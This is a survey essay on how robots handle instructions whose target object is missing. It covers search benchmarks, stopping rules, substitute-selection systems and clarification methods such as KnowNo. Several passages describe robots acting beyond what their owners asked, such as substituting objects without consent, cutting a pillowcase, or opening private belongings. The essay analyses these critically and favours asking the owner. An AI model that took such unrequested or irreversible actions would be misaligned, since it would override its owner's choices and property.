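The researchers started from REVERIE, a set of instructions for finding objects in photographic scans of real buildings. A language model wrote an infeasible version of each instruction. For example, "Go to the laundry room off the garage and turn off the exhaust fan" became an instruction to go to the same room and sit on the stool, which wasn't on the list of objects there. A vision-language detector called GLIP then checked every panorama of the room, and if it detected a stool, the language model had to choose another object. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2%. Both instructions in a pair share a starting point and a target room, so an agent can't use the route to tell which is infeasible. The main test has 718 pairs in ten buildings new to the agents.

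At each step the agent can move to a neighbouring viewpoint, stop and identify the target, or answer NOT-FOUND. A simple count of correct answers would reward an agent that answers NOT-FOUND from the doorway and happens to be right. The researchers therefore score the agents with a measure called REV-SPL (reach, explore, verify), which they adapted from a standard measure of navigation efficiency:

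REV-SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sʳᵢ · Sᵈᵢ · Cᵢ · [ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)] · min(1, pᵢ/ℓᵢ)

For each of the N instructions, Sʳ is 1 if the agent reached the right room and 0 if it didn't. Sᵈ is 1 if it decided correctly between found and NOT-FOUND. C is the share of the room's objects that came into the agent's view. The agent's path through the room has length p, and a reference search has length ℓ. If the instruction mentions a landmark, such as "beside the chair", the reference search visits the viewpoints from which the original target was visible. Otherwise it keeps moving to whichever neighbouring viewpoint reveals the most new objects.

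An agent that is in the wrong room or gives the wrong answer scores nothing. An agent that gets both right loses half its score if it walks twice as far as the reference search or only half as far. Penalizing a shorter search is sensible when the object is absent. It is odder when the object is present, because under the formula as written, an agent that sees the stool from the doorway and stops there also scores nothing.

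In the researchers' own method, ROAM, a navigator trained on room labels gets the agent to the right room. A language model then directs the search, using descriptions of each view and estimates of how much open floor lies in each direction. ROAM reports "found" as soon as a detector's confidence passes a threshold, and NOT-FOUND only when it has evidence that the search is complete, meaning that the agent has nowhere left to go or no steps left. The researchers compared ROAM with DUET, a navigation network trained on example routes, and with three agents run by language models.

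| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAM (GPT-3.5) | 58.6% | 37.6% | 6.1% |
| ROAM (GPT-4o) | 62.6% | 41.4% | 5.6% |
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with numbered viewpoints | 39.4% | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% |

These scores are all very low, since the highest possible REV-SPL is 100%. They are low partly because of navigation, as even ROAM failed to reach the right room about 40% of the time. The measure also gives little credit for correct behavior. ROAM with GPT-3.5 did the right thing in 37.6% of episodes but earned only 6.1 points, or about a sixth of full credit per correct episode on average. The scores therefore understate how well the agents can tell whether an object is present.

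But they aren't good at it either. When ROAM with GPT-3.5 reached the room, it decided correctly about 64% of the time. Half of the instructions are infeasible, so an agent that always answered NOT-FOUND would be right about half the time. The language models are also old. Much stronger models were available when the paper appeared in April 2026 and might do considerably better.

Premature NOT-FOUND answers were a particular problem when the researchers simply gave an existing agent the new action and trained it on reference searches. There are many reasonable ways to search a room, and nothing in an example search shows when the agent has seen enough. An agent that imitates these examples learns that searches end in NOT-FOUND, but not when that answer is justified. DUET saw about 70% of the objects in the room on average, compared with 82% for ROAM.

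ROAM also sometimes answered NOT-FOUND when the object was there. In 55.7% of these cases it had failed to reach the right room, in 31.0% it had failed to recognise the object, and in the remaining 13.3% it had controlled the search poorly. If a shirt is in the bedroom and the robot searches the study, it has no chance of finding the shirt, so by Bayes' rule the failed search shouldn't lower its belief that the shirt is in the bedroom. A robot should therefore make sure it is in the right room before it answers NOT-FOUND.

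No action in the test opens a drawer or moves anything, so the results only cover looking around a room. The test leaves out looking inside things, which is what the strongest argument for searching is about.

### When to stop

Arkin and colleagues use a simple stopping rule. Their robot keeps lifting or pushing an object until its uncertainty, measured by entropy, falls below a threshold that the researchers found by experiment. The same rule would work for a missing shirt, even though a failed search can leave the robot less certain than before. If the robot starts out 80% sure that there is a shirt, and a search that would find a present shirt half the time finds nothing, the robot is then 67% sure and should keep looking. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for how long the next search would take or how bad a wrong answer would be.

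*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem in which delay reduces the reward for a correct answer. A robot gets a task such as "locate the barrel with the hazardous content" in a place it has never seen. It receives +1 if it ends the task correctly, −1 if it ends it wrongly, and 0 for every other action. Each action before it ends the task multiplies the final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so the robot gains by checking only if the check improves its answer enough to outweigh the discount. The task also ends if the robot reaches a limit on the total number of actions.

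In the shirt example, the discount factor γ is set to 0.9 and each search counts as one action. After the first failed search, "there is no shirt in this room" has a 0.77 probability of being right, so answering immediately is worth 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. A second search of the same quality would raise the average value of the answer to 0.91, or 0.82 after the discount, so the robot should search again. If it still finds nothing, answering immediately is worth 0.89. A third search would raise the average value to 0.98, or 0.88 after the discount, so the robot should stop and report that there is no shirt.

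The best choice changes if mistakes matter more. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 instead of 1, perhaps because the owner will go out and buy a shirt. After two failed searches, answering at once is now worth only 0.72 and searching a third time is worth 0.85, so the robot should search again.

A real building has too many possible states for these sums, so Ravichandran and colleagues have a language model, GPT-5.1, choose each of the robot's actions, including when to answer. The model bases its choices on a running list of what the robot has confirmed, what it has ruled out and what is still uncertain. If a search of the map for "red backpack" finds nothing, the model can widen it to "backpack" and then "bag", and send the robot to inspect the candidates. The robot can also move things out of the way, and it found the hazardous barrel by pulling tarps off two barrels and reading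 the signs underneath. This is much closer to opening a drawer than anything in *VLN-NF*. Widening the search is useful for a missing shirt too, as long as the robot checks what it found against the word "shirt" before folding anything. Otherwise "shirt" can become "clothes" and then "fabric", and the robot settles on the towel.

On a four-legged Spot robot, the system completed 13 of 15 tasks, while a version that treated its first map query as correct completed 3. The researchers assume that the robot can always observe the necessary information once it inspects the right place, so no task had "there isn't one" as the right answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that searching and checking find things, but it doesn't test whether the language model would stop searching at a sensible point.

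The same experiment gives a rough idea of how long a search takes. The robot needed 223 seconds per task on average, compared with 175 for a version that received step-by-step instructions. A person who knows where everything is could therefore have saved the robot about 48 seconds, but the robot would have had to interrupt them. That delay is modest for an owner who is busy elsewhere but long for somebody standing next to the robot who can see that the drawer is empty, so the robot should search less before speaking when it detects that someone is beside it.

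A harder objection is that the shirt may be somewhere the robot should not look. A guest's suitcase and a teenager's wardrobe are both likely places for a shirt. A robot that moves things to see behind them may also pull a pan off a stove. The reward above doesn't account for either problem, because it counts opening a suitcase as one step, the same as turning the camera. A designer could set a separate penalty for searching each place, or let the robot open only what the owner has named or approved in advance and require it to ask about the rest.

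Limits like these also restrict what the robot can conclude. If it may not open the suitcase, it can't rule out a shirt inside by searching elsewhere. An honest report would be "There is no shirt on the bed or in the drawer, and I haven't opened the suitcase." The owner can then decide whether the robot should open it.

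## The case for using a substitute

Sometimes a robot searches everywhere it is allowed to look and still can't find the object. Suppose a host asks for a tray to carry the drinks, and the kitchen has no tray but does have a large plate. A person sent to fetch the tray would bring the drinks in on the plate, and the host would hardly notice. A robot that only reported that there was no tray would be correct, but the guests would still be without drinks.

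People name an object in an instruction because they expect it to serve a purpose. If the object is missing, the purpose usually remains, and something else may serve it nearly as well. The standard example is the Apollo 13 mission of 1970, when a carbon dioxide filter built from a sock, a plastic bag, book covers and duct tape helped to save the three astronauts (Nair, Balloch and Chernova, 2019, *Tool Macgyvering*). Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, give the makeshift ventilators of the COVID-19 pandemic as another example, and expect robots to need the same skill in space, under water and at disaster sites. In such places there may be nobody to ask, or no time to wait for an answer.

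Ordinary planning software fails when a solution requires an action its rules don't allow. Gizzi and colleagues imagine a robot that must exit a room and leave the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses the switch. The robot could push a box onto the switch, but its rules only let it push boxes onto empty floor, so the planner reports failure. A household robot that works like this would need its owner's help every time something is missing.

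### Choosing a stand-in

Overall similarity is a poor guide to which substitute will work. *What Stands-in for a Missing Tool?* (Thosar, Mueller and Zug, 2018) describes a tray as rigid, rectangular, flat, wooden and brown. A mouse pad is also rectangular and flat, but it is soft and would sag if used to carry glasses. A plate differs from the tray in shape and colour, but it is rigid and fairly flat, as carrying requires.

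Their system, ERSATZ (German for "substitute"), works out which properties matter from a collection of familiar objects. It finds the physical properties that usually occur together with a function such as supporting or containing things. If most objects that give good support are hard, and trays are hard, then hardness is relevant to replacing a tray. ERSATZ then compares the relevant properties of the missing tool, A, with the typical properties of a candidate, B:

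J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A candidate's score is the number of properties shared by two sets, the missing object's relevant properties and the candidate's typical ones, divided by the number of properties in either set. In an invented example, the tray's relevant properties are {hard, flat}, while a plate is typically {hard, flat, light} and a mouse pad {soft, flat, light}. The plate scores 2/3 and the mouse pad 1/4. In the tests a candidate needed more than 0.35, so the plate would pass and the mouse pad would fail. The threshold also lets ERSATZ reject every object in the room. One weakness of the formula is that irrelevant properties count against a candidate. Being light lowers the plate's score from 1 to 2/3, although a light tray is no worse than a heavy one.

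The researchers gave 14 experts and ERSATZ the same 22 scenarios, each with a missing tool and five randomly chosen objects, and their choices agreed in 20. For this test, an expert had estimated properties such as weight and rigidity. Thosar, Mueller and colleagues replaced these estimates with measurements of 110 objects, made with cameras, a robot arm, a scale and a ramp, in *From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019). This time ERSATZ's choices agreed with those of 21 experts in all 11 scenarios. ERSATZ can accept more than one of the five objects, which makes agreement easier. The robot did not use any of the substitutes, so the tests show that it would choose objects a person would choose, but not whether those objects would do the job.

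Shrivatsav, Nair and Chernova (2019), in *Tool Substitution with Shape and Material Reasoning Using Dual Neural Networks*, start from the action instead of the missing tool. For an action such as scooping, one neural network scores how closely a candidate's 3D shape matches the shapes of ordinary scoops. A second network scores how closely its material, scanned with a handheld spectrometer, matches materials that suit the action. The system ranks the candidates by the product of the two scores, so a foam mallet would rank low for hitting even if it had the right shape.

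The experiment used 30 real objects and six actions: hitting, cutting, scooping, flipping, poking and raking. The researchers made 36 sets of ten objects, each with one suitable substitute and nine unsuitable ones.

| Ranking by | Right object first | Right object in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and material | 53% | 86% |
| Shape only | 28% | 67% |
| Material only | 22% | 58% |
| Random order | 5% | 14% |

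The figures in the last row are oddly low. A random order should put the right object first in about 10% of the sets and in the top five in about half of them, so the real advantage over chance is smaller than the table suggests. The combination is still clearly better than either score alone, but in almost half of the sets the robot would have started with an object that doesn't work. A closed metal can ranked second for scooping because its shiny surface appeared hollow in the depth camera's images. Shrivatsav and colleagues consider practical use a significant challenge.

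A robot can catch such mistakes by trying the object out. In Nair and colleagues' method, the robot physically tests the best-ranked substitute and moves on to the next if it fails. They demonstrated the testing on tools the robot had built itself. Its first hammer broke apart on impact, so it built another from different parts, which worked. A single attempt to scoop beans with the closed can would reveal the mistake.

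Thosar and colleagues point out that trying every object as a substitute takes time and may damage unsuitable ones, such as a plastic bottle used as a hammer. Some tests also require doing the task itself. The robot can't find out whether a pillowcase makes good rags without cutting it up.

### Replacing the object in the plan

These methods choose a tool but don't fit it into a longer task. *Integrating Multi-Purpose Natural Language Understanding, Robot's Memory, and Symbolic Planning* (Wächter, Ovchinnikova and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that does both on ARMAR-III, a humanoid kitchen robot from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Before it plans, the robot checks whether its memory contains each object in the goal. If one is missing, it looks for a replacement and rewrites the goal. It does the same if a step fails because an object isn't where the robot expected it.

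One way it finds replacements is from text. The researchers counted how often nouns and verbs occur together in a large collection of books, in phrases such as "drink the juice" or "cut with a knife". For an activity a, the similarity of two objects is the product of their normalised frequencies with that verb:

r(o₁, o₂ | a) = f(o₁, a) × f(o₂, a)

The best replacement for a missing object depends on the activity. A fork is the most likely replacement for a spoon for eating, while a stirrer is more likely if the spoon was needed for stirring. The robot can also compare shapes. In a demonstration, it didn't find the salad bowl in its usual place and chose a container of similar shape. When the user asked for lemonade and there was none, it offered multivitamin juice, which people also drink.

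ARMAR-III replaces an object only after the user agrees. In a simulation with eight untrained users, it proposed six replacements and the users accepted four. Six is too few to estimate a rate from, but a robot that didn't wait for consent would have made all six. One proposal failed because the user wanted two glasses on the table and the robot suggested red cups, but there was only one red cup.

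### COWP

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the user from the process in *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds*. Their system, COWP, combines the language model GPT-3 with a conventional planner, which makes plans using rules about what each action requires and achieves.

Before each action, COWP checks whether the plan still works. It receives a list of facts about the surroundings, such as that the cup is broken, and prompts GPT-3 to judge whether the action is suitable given those facts. If GPT-3's output is that a robot shouldn't pour water into a broken cup, COWP adds a rule that the cup must be intact, and the planner makes a new plan, which may use another cup.

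If there is no other cup, the planner cannot make a plan, so COWP looks for a substitute. It asks GPT-3 about each object in the surroundings, with questions such as "Is it suitable to hold steak with a chopping board?" Every yes becomes a new rule the planner can use. If several objects would do, COWP asks GPT-3 which is the most suitable. For steak, the answer should be a plate rather than a chopping board. If none of the answers leads to a plan, COWP reports that there is no solution.

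Because GPT-3 never writes the plan, it can't send the robot to an object that isn't there or assign an action the robot can't perform. But performance declined when the researchers replaced "suitable" in the question with "possible" or "recommended". That makes sense for "possible" at least, since it is possible to drink water from a saucepan.

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Ding and colleagues showed crowdworkers the steps of an everyday task, such as drinking water or setting the table, and asked them to describe a problem that might occur at one of the steps. They received 690 answers and kept 561 as valid. After merging near-duplicates such as "broken" and "shattered", they had between 16 and 27 different problems for each of the six tasks. The crowdworkers' answers are a better source than the researchers' own imagination, and they included missing cups as well as dirty cups,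 dry taps and power cuts.

Each test took place in a simulated dining setting with a random half of 86 possible objects present. The robot got the identities of these objects directly from the simulator, so it couldn't mistake a towel for a napkin. Six volunteers, all engineering graduate students, judged the solutions by everyday standards, under which a saucepan would count as a poor substitute for a cup.

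COWP had a higher success rate than three other methods in all six tasks, averaged over 150 trials for each. The first method was the planner without any additional knowledge, and the second was a planner with an outside source of information about half of the objects. In the third, GPT-3 wrote the whole plan and got up to 100 attempts to produce one that used only available objects. The plain planner and GPT-3 alone were the weakest in most tasks, the planner because it couldn't adapt and GPT-3 because the robot often couldn't carry out its plans.

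Missing objects were among the easier problems for COWP. It did well at setting the table, where the robot could easily find other tableware, and less well at cleaning the floor, where the problem was often a power cut or a broken plug. This supports the case for substitution, but a dining room is a favourable place to test it because many of the things there do nearly the same job. Problems involving Coke also had a high success rate because the robot easily found an alternative, though the volunteers who judged those alternatives had not asked for a Coke themselves.

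In the demonstration on a real robot, the task was to deliver a cup for drinking water. The robot found the cup with a knife, a fork and a spoon in it. GPT-3 answered that the cup wasn't suitable and that a bowl would do, so the robot brought a bowl. Although the robot had a reason for each step, it replaced a cup it had already found, when most people would have tipped out the cutlery.

### Making the named object usable

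*ADAPT* (Chen, Liang et al., 2026) handles this kind of problem without a substitute. Its simulated test covers cases where the object exists but the agent can't properly use it yet, such as a microwave that is already running or a dirty cloth that the agent should put in a drawer. Before the agent uses such an object, a VLM compares the camera image with one reference picture of a usable object and one of an unusable object. If the object is unusable, a language model chooses a remedy, such as waiting or washing the cloth, and the agent then continues with the original action. By the same logic, the robot with the cup would have emptied it.

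In rooms new to the agents, ADAPT raised the success rate of one agent from 9.3% to 16.2% and that of a stronger one from 19.4% to 21.1%. On tasks with an unusable object, Chen and colleagues report that the stronger agent improved from 6.2% to 27.7%. This comparison presumably covers only some of those tasks, because they make up about half of the test and a gain that large on all of them would have raised the overall rate by about ten points. A version that received the true state of every object from the simulator reached 46.2%. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in recognising an object's state, such as whether the cloth is dirty, but the agent still failed more than half of the tasks when it had this information.

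ADAPT doesn't address the case of a missing shirt, because its target object is always present. But it does suggest that before a robot replaces an object, it should check whether it can make the requested one usable.

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a planner that adds uncertain hypotheses to an incomplete world model, makes a plan that relies on them, and acts to verify them. A robot could test a substitute this way, treating "this plate will carry four glasses" as a hypothesis and trying it with one glass first.

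Even a robot that knew everything about what objects can do would still have to work out why the user wanted the one they named. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-3, and a current one would very probably make fewer mistakes about what can hold a steak, but better general knowledge doesn't remove this difficulty. One language-model planner turned on a shower because there was no washing machine.

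### What the user wants the object for

Thosar and colleagues observe that a heeled shoe can replace a hammer for driving in a nail, but a hammer can't replace a shoe in general. They therefore study only substitutes for tools that a task requires, not for objects wanted for themselves.

The case for using a substitute depends on whether the person wants the object itself or only what it does. A cook who asks a robot to move beans into a pot with a scoop wants the beans in the pot, so a mug will do if it can move them. Someone who asks for a shirt to wear wants the shirt itself, and she can't wear a towel instead, however clean and neatly folded it is.

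The grammar of an instruction gives the robot a clue about whether a substitute will do. Wächter and colleagues record whether a noun is the instrument of a verb, as in "cut with a knife", or the thing acted on, as in "cut the bread". People usually want an instrument for its function, and often want the thing acted on for itself. Both patterns have exceptions. Lemonade is the thing acted on in "drink the lemonade", but a thirsty person may be just as happy with juice. A person who asks to have the cake cut with the knife from her wedding wants that particular knife.

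A robot also needs to know how much of the instruction it may change. Nair and colleagues distinguish three levels of change, using the example of joining two boards with a screw and a screwdriver. The robot can replace only the object, and turn the screw with a knife. It can replace the object and the action, and drive the screw in with a hammer. Or it can change the object, the action and the effect, and tie the boards together with a rope. All three attach the boards. The further the robot moves from the instruction, the more it relies on having understood the goal. For example, a hammered screw would be a poor choice if the owner plans to take the boards apart next week.

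"Fold a shirt" names an action and an object but not the goal, so what the robot should do when there is a towel but no shirt depends on facts the instruction doesn't contain.

Suppose the owner has just bought the robot and wants it to practise folding. The towel is a reasonable substitute, since it also needs gripping, smoothing and lining up at the edges. It is a worse one if she wants to see how the robot handles sleeves. If she is recording demonstrations to train a VLA, a recording of the robot folding a towel, labelled "fold a shirt", is worse than no recording, because it teaches the network to treat towels as shirts.

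Now suppose she is dressing for work and wants a shirt to put on. A towel won't do, but a clean blouse might, so substitution is still possible, though with far fewer objects. The robot couldn't tell from the properties that ERSATZ measures, such as flatness, rigidity and weight, whether the blouse fits her or belongs to her daughter. A system like COWP could rule out the towel by asking GPT-3 whether it is suitable to wear one to work, but it would need to know that she was getting dressed, and the robot in the bedroom has heard only "fold a shirt".

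In the third case she says "cut up the old shirt for rags". She wants rags, and a cotton pillowcase would supply the cloth just as well. Judged by function, the pillowcase is the best substitute of the three, but cutting it up would be the worst mistake, because her permission to destroy the old shirt doesn't extend to other things with similar properties. The distinction between function and the thing itself can therefore give the robot a reason to reject a substitute, but it isn't enough on its own to justify using one.

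### What the robot cannot see

The pillowcase illustrates a more general objection, that a substitute can be right in every way the robot can measure and still be wrong. The plate may belong to a neighbour, the multivitamin juice may contain a fruit to which the user is allergic, and the mug in the bean jar may be the only thing the user has left from her grandmother. The robot can't learn any of this from a point cloud, a spectrometer reading or a count of verbs in books, and a language model can't account for it unless somebody has mentioned it. The person who named the object may have had such reasons, or may have used the first word that came to mind.

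Defenders of substitution can argue that the robot doesn't need to know whether the owner will welcome a substitute, as long as it only does things the owner can reverse and says what it did. If it is asked to fold a shirt and can't find one, it can fold a towel and say, "I couldn't find a shirt, so I folded the towel," which takes a few seconds to hear. An owner who minds can shake out the towel, so the robot is useful when the substitute is welcome and does almost no harm when it isn't. The same rule would stop the robot from cutting a pillowcase, because the owner couldn't undo the cut.

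This reply works for folding, but other acts need more care about when the robot speaks. It has to announce a substitution while the user can still refuse it. If it pours a different juice, for example, it has to tell the user with the allergy before she drinks it. The robot also has to allow for accidents. Carrying drinks on the neighbour's plate is reversible unless the robot drops it, so the owner might let the robot use only things she has approved for everyday use. These restrictions make the robot somewhat less useful, particularly in emergencies, where the case for improvisation is strongest. The Apollo 13 astronauts couldn't have built their filter if they had been limited to a list of approved items.

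A robot can announce a substitution only if it has a record of making one. ARMAR-III and COWP have this record because they detect that the named object is missing or unusable before they choose another. A VLA that handles the wrong object has no such record, so it can't announce the substitution.

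## The case for reporting the absence and asking

A robot that is told to fold a shirt, finds none, and folds a towel instead has made a decision for its owner. It could also have looked for a shirt in the dryer, waited for the laundry to finish, or dropped the task. The instruction doesn't indicate which option she would mind least, but she knows, and she is usually close enough to ask.

Besides revealing the user's preferences, asking can expose mistakes about what is in the room. If she asks for a shirt and the robot has none in its record, one of them is probably wrong. If she is wrong, she needs to know, because she may be counting on a clean shirt for tomorrow. If the robot mistook a crumpled shirt for a towel, it can report "I see a towel and a pillowcase on the bed, but no shirt", and she can answer that the towel is the shirt. An unnecessary question takes some time and patience,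 but it changes nothing in the room.

People who follow instructions often ask for clarification too. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025) cites a finding that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions in which one person carries out another's instructions.

### Refusing, asking and offering

Papers on this subject often count any response other than acting as a success, but these responses differ a lot in what they leave the owner to do.

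A robot *refuses* when it says "I can't fold a shirt, because I don't see one" and stops. The owner learns that the shirt is missing, but she has to give a new instruction. A robot asks an *open question* when it says "I don't see a shirt. What should I do?" This invites her to decide, but from the next room she can't see the choices. A robot *offers a named substitute* when it says "I don't see a shirt. Shall I fold the towel?" and waits for her consent, which she can give or refuse in one word.

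Making an offer takes more skill than asking an open question because the robot has to pick a sensible substitute. It needs the same knowledge as a robot that substitutes on its own, but the owner can refuse a bad choice. The kitchen robot ARMAR-III offered substitutes in this way. However, an offer can narrow the owner's attention. She may agree to the towel because the robot mentioned it, and never think of the drawer. The robot can avoid this by mentioning the drawer too, though this makes the offer longer.

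The robot should refuse when no change to the request would make it acceptable, or when the owner has said she wants this shirt or nothing.

### Wording the question to fit the problem

Asking "Which one?" is useless when no object matches the instruction. *Talk-to-Resolve* (Pramanick, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that works out how the scene differs from the instruction and words its question to fit. In the paper's main example, a person asks for the red container from the dining table. The robot drives to the table, finds only a blue plastic container, and asks whether to bring that instead.

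The system first turns the instruction into a plan and waits to look for the object until the robot reaches the place where the object should be. A neural network then generates a short caption for each region of the camera image, such as "a blue container". The system compares each caption with the phrase in the instruction, using word embeddings weighted by whether each word names an object, an attribute or a landmark. It discards captions below a similarity threshold and merges captions that describe the same thing. It then checks whether the remaining captions mention the right kind of object, how many there are, and whether their attributes match. The result is one of seven states, six of which have a question template.

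The table shows these templates applied to shirts. The last column gives the system's F1 score for each state. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses the state or reports it wrongly.

| Instruction mentions | Robot sees | Robot's reply | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red shirt | one red shirt | (no question) | 0.68 |
| a red shirt | one blue shirt | "I see a shirt, but it's blue. Should I continue?" | 0.73 |
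| a red shirt | one shirt of unclear colour | "I see a shirt, but not sure if it's red. Should I continue?" | 0.75 |
| a shirt | one white shirt | "I see a white shirt. Should I continue?" | 0.85 |
| a shirt | a blue and a white shirt | "I see a blue shirt and a white shirt. Which one did you mean?" | 0.76 |
| a white shirt | two white shirts | "I see two white shirts. Which one did you mean?" | 0.65 |
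| a red shirt | no shirt | "I can't find any red shirt. What should I do?" | 0.94 |

The system was best at recognising that the object was missing. This is encouraging, although the test was modest. It used 322 pairs of an indoor photograph and an instruction, which the researchers wrote and labelled themselves. They also rightly treat "not found" as a possible detection error. In one photograph the captioning network overlooked a grey stone sink, so the system reported that it couldn't find a silver sink. The better reply would have been that there was a sink, but it was grey.

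When the red shirt is missing, the robot offers the blue one, but if there is no shirt at all, it asks an open question and doesn't mention the towel. This is reasonable, since a shirt of another colour is more likely to be acceptable than a towel. But it means the owner gets the least helpful question when she most needs to know what is in the room. The robot also asks unnecessary questions. If the owner says "fold a shirt" and there is only one, she has no reason to confirm that it is white.

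Her answer can also cause trouble. The system treats anything other than a direct answer as a new description of the same object and runs it through the same steps. That would work for "the crumpled white one", but if she said "try the dryer", the robot would apparently start comparing its captions with "the dryer".

Seventeen of the researchers' colleagues rated the naturalness of the questions at 4.02 out of 5 on average, against 3.08 for an earlier system called INGRESS. They rated correctness at 3.46 and 3.0, respectively. The raters judged the questions on paper and had no task that depended on the answers, so the study can't show whether the questions saved anybody trouble.

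### Sorting commands before asking

A planner built on a language model receives the scene as text and needs some way to decide whether to ask. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) divides commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible ones. The system first estimates the language model's uncertainty about the command. If the uncertainty is low, the system treats the command as clear. Otherwise, the language model receives a description of the situation and classifies the command as ambiguous or infeasible. If the command is ambiguous, the robot asks a question about it.

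"Fold a shirt" fits badly into this scheme when there is no shirt. The words are clear, so the language model's uncertainty may be low, in which case the system never checks whether the command is infeasible. If it does check, "infeasible" is the accurate label, but the system only asks questions about ambiguous commands, even though a question could rescue the task here. The dataset that goes with the system doesn't settle how it would behave. According to Ivanova and colleagues, "infeasible" there concerns what the robot specialises in, and a typical ambiguous command is "cook something delicious". A laundry robot in a room without shirts matches neither category, because folding is its specialty and the instruction is precise.

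### Conformal prediction

After sorting, a designer still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo that sets this threshold from data, with a statistical guarantee. KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The language model then gives each letter a probability.

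These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the system doesn't take them at face value. It uses *conformal prediction*, a method for turning any model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The designer first picks an acceptable error rate ε, say 0.15, and collects a calibration set of N scenarios, each with the correct option marked. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each scenario i, the system computes

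κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ)[yᵢ],

where f(xᵢ)[yᵢ] is the probability that the language model gave to the correct option yᵢ. A high κ means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. The system sorts the 400 values from low to high and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, which here is ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341. This value is q̂. In a new scenario x, the *prediction set* contains every option whose probability is high enough:

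C(x) = { y : f(x)[y] ≥ 1 − q̂ }.

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it presents the options that remain and asks.

The guarantee follows from a simple counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the calibration scenarios, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions when the system sorts it in with the others. The chance that it lands in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set. So

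P(correct option ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scenarios. To guard against an unlucky calibration set, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter setting, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets they might have collected. For tasks with several steps, they score each sequence by its least confident step and calibrate on whole sequences.

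If people give good answers, the guarantee about sets also applies to tasks. If the set contains only the right option, the robot does it, and if it contains others too, the person picks the right one. The robot therefore fails only when the right option isn't in the set.

This bedroom example uses invented numbers and a q̂ of 0.80, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.20. The two columns show a language model that spreads probability across several options and one that puts most of it on the towel.

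| Option | Unsure | Sure of the towel |
|---|---|---|
| A) Fold the towel | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| B) Fold the pillowcase | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| C) Look for a shirt in the drawer | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| D) Fold nothing | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| E) An option not listed here | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In the unsure case, A and C remain, and the robot asks whether to fold the towel or look in the drawer. That is about as good a question as it could ask. In the other case, only A remains, and the robot folds the towel without asking.

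Calibration is supposed to prevent this. If the calibration set included many scenarios with missing objects, and the language model was often wrongly sure of a substitute, the right options would have had low probabilities. That would raise q̂ and lower the probability an option needs to be included in the set, so C and perhaps E would stay in. But the guarantee is an average over all scenarios, and missing objects may be rare. Suppose they make up 5% of instructions and the target is 85%. The robot could make an unannounced substitution every time an object is missing and still meet the target, as long as it succeeded in about 90% of the other cases. A designer could avoid this by calibrating separately on scenarios where nothing on the object list matches the instruction, which would give those scenarios their own guarantee.

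Option E stands for every plan that the language model didn't list, which makes it different from the "none of these" candidate that a grounding system needs when no object fits. E may be right because the shirt is missing and the owner would like the robot to come back later, or because the shirt is in the drawer and the model didn't list looking there. If E is in the set and correct, the person supplies the missing plan, so the question is open-ended even when the list is poor. If E is the only option left, the robot would carry it out under the rule as stated, but E doesn't specify an action, so the robot should ask then too. E's probability can also reflect biases unrelated to the room. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it favoured the letters D and E over A and B.

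KnowNo met its target success rate in the researchers' tests. A mobile robot in an office kitchen had to dispose of or put away objects on the counter. Some instructions were easy to get wrong, such as one to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the two bowls was metal. With a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of tasks. A simpler method, which adds up the probabilities of the likeliest options until the total passes a cutoff, had to ask in 81% of tasks to do equally well. With no help, the robot chose correctly 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, the robot still met the target but asked in 86% of tasks, because the method generally compensates for a weaker model by asking more often.

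Ren and colleagues assume that the text describes the objects in the scene completely, that the robot can execute whatever plan it chooses, and that people answer faithfully. These assumptions matter more for missing objects than for ambiguous ones. The first fails if the missing shirt is in a drawer and the description omits it. It also fails if the detector labels a towel "shirt", because nothing in the list given to the language model then shows that the shirt is missing.

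The rule can also produce pointless questions. Ren and colleagues extend the guarantee to cases with several acceptable answers, such as a request for a soda when there is a Coke and a Sprite. The set then contains at least one acceptable option, but the robot still asks if it contains both.

### A harder test of when to ask

*AmbiK* is a set of 1,000 pairs of text-only kitchen tasks. Each pair has an ambiguous instruction and a nearly identical clear one. For example, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one, the ambiguous instruction tells the robot to pour coffee into "a mug" and the clear one says "a ceramic mug". About 42% of the ambiguous tasks depend on the user's preferences, and the robot should ask about those. Roughly as many depend on common sense, such as using a toaster to toast bread, and the robot should mostly manage those without asking. The remaining 15.5% concern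 safety, where Ivanova and colleagues are more forgiving of obvious questions.

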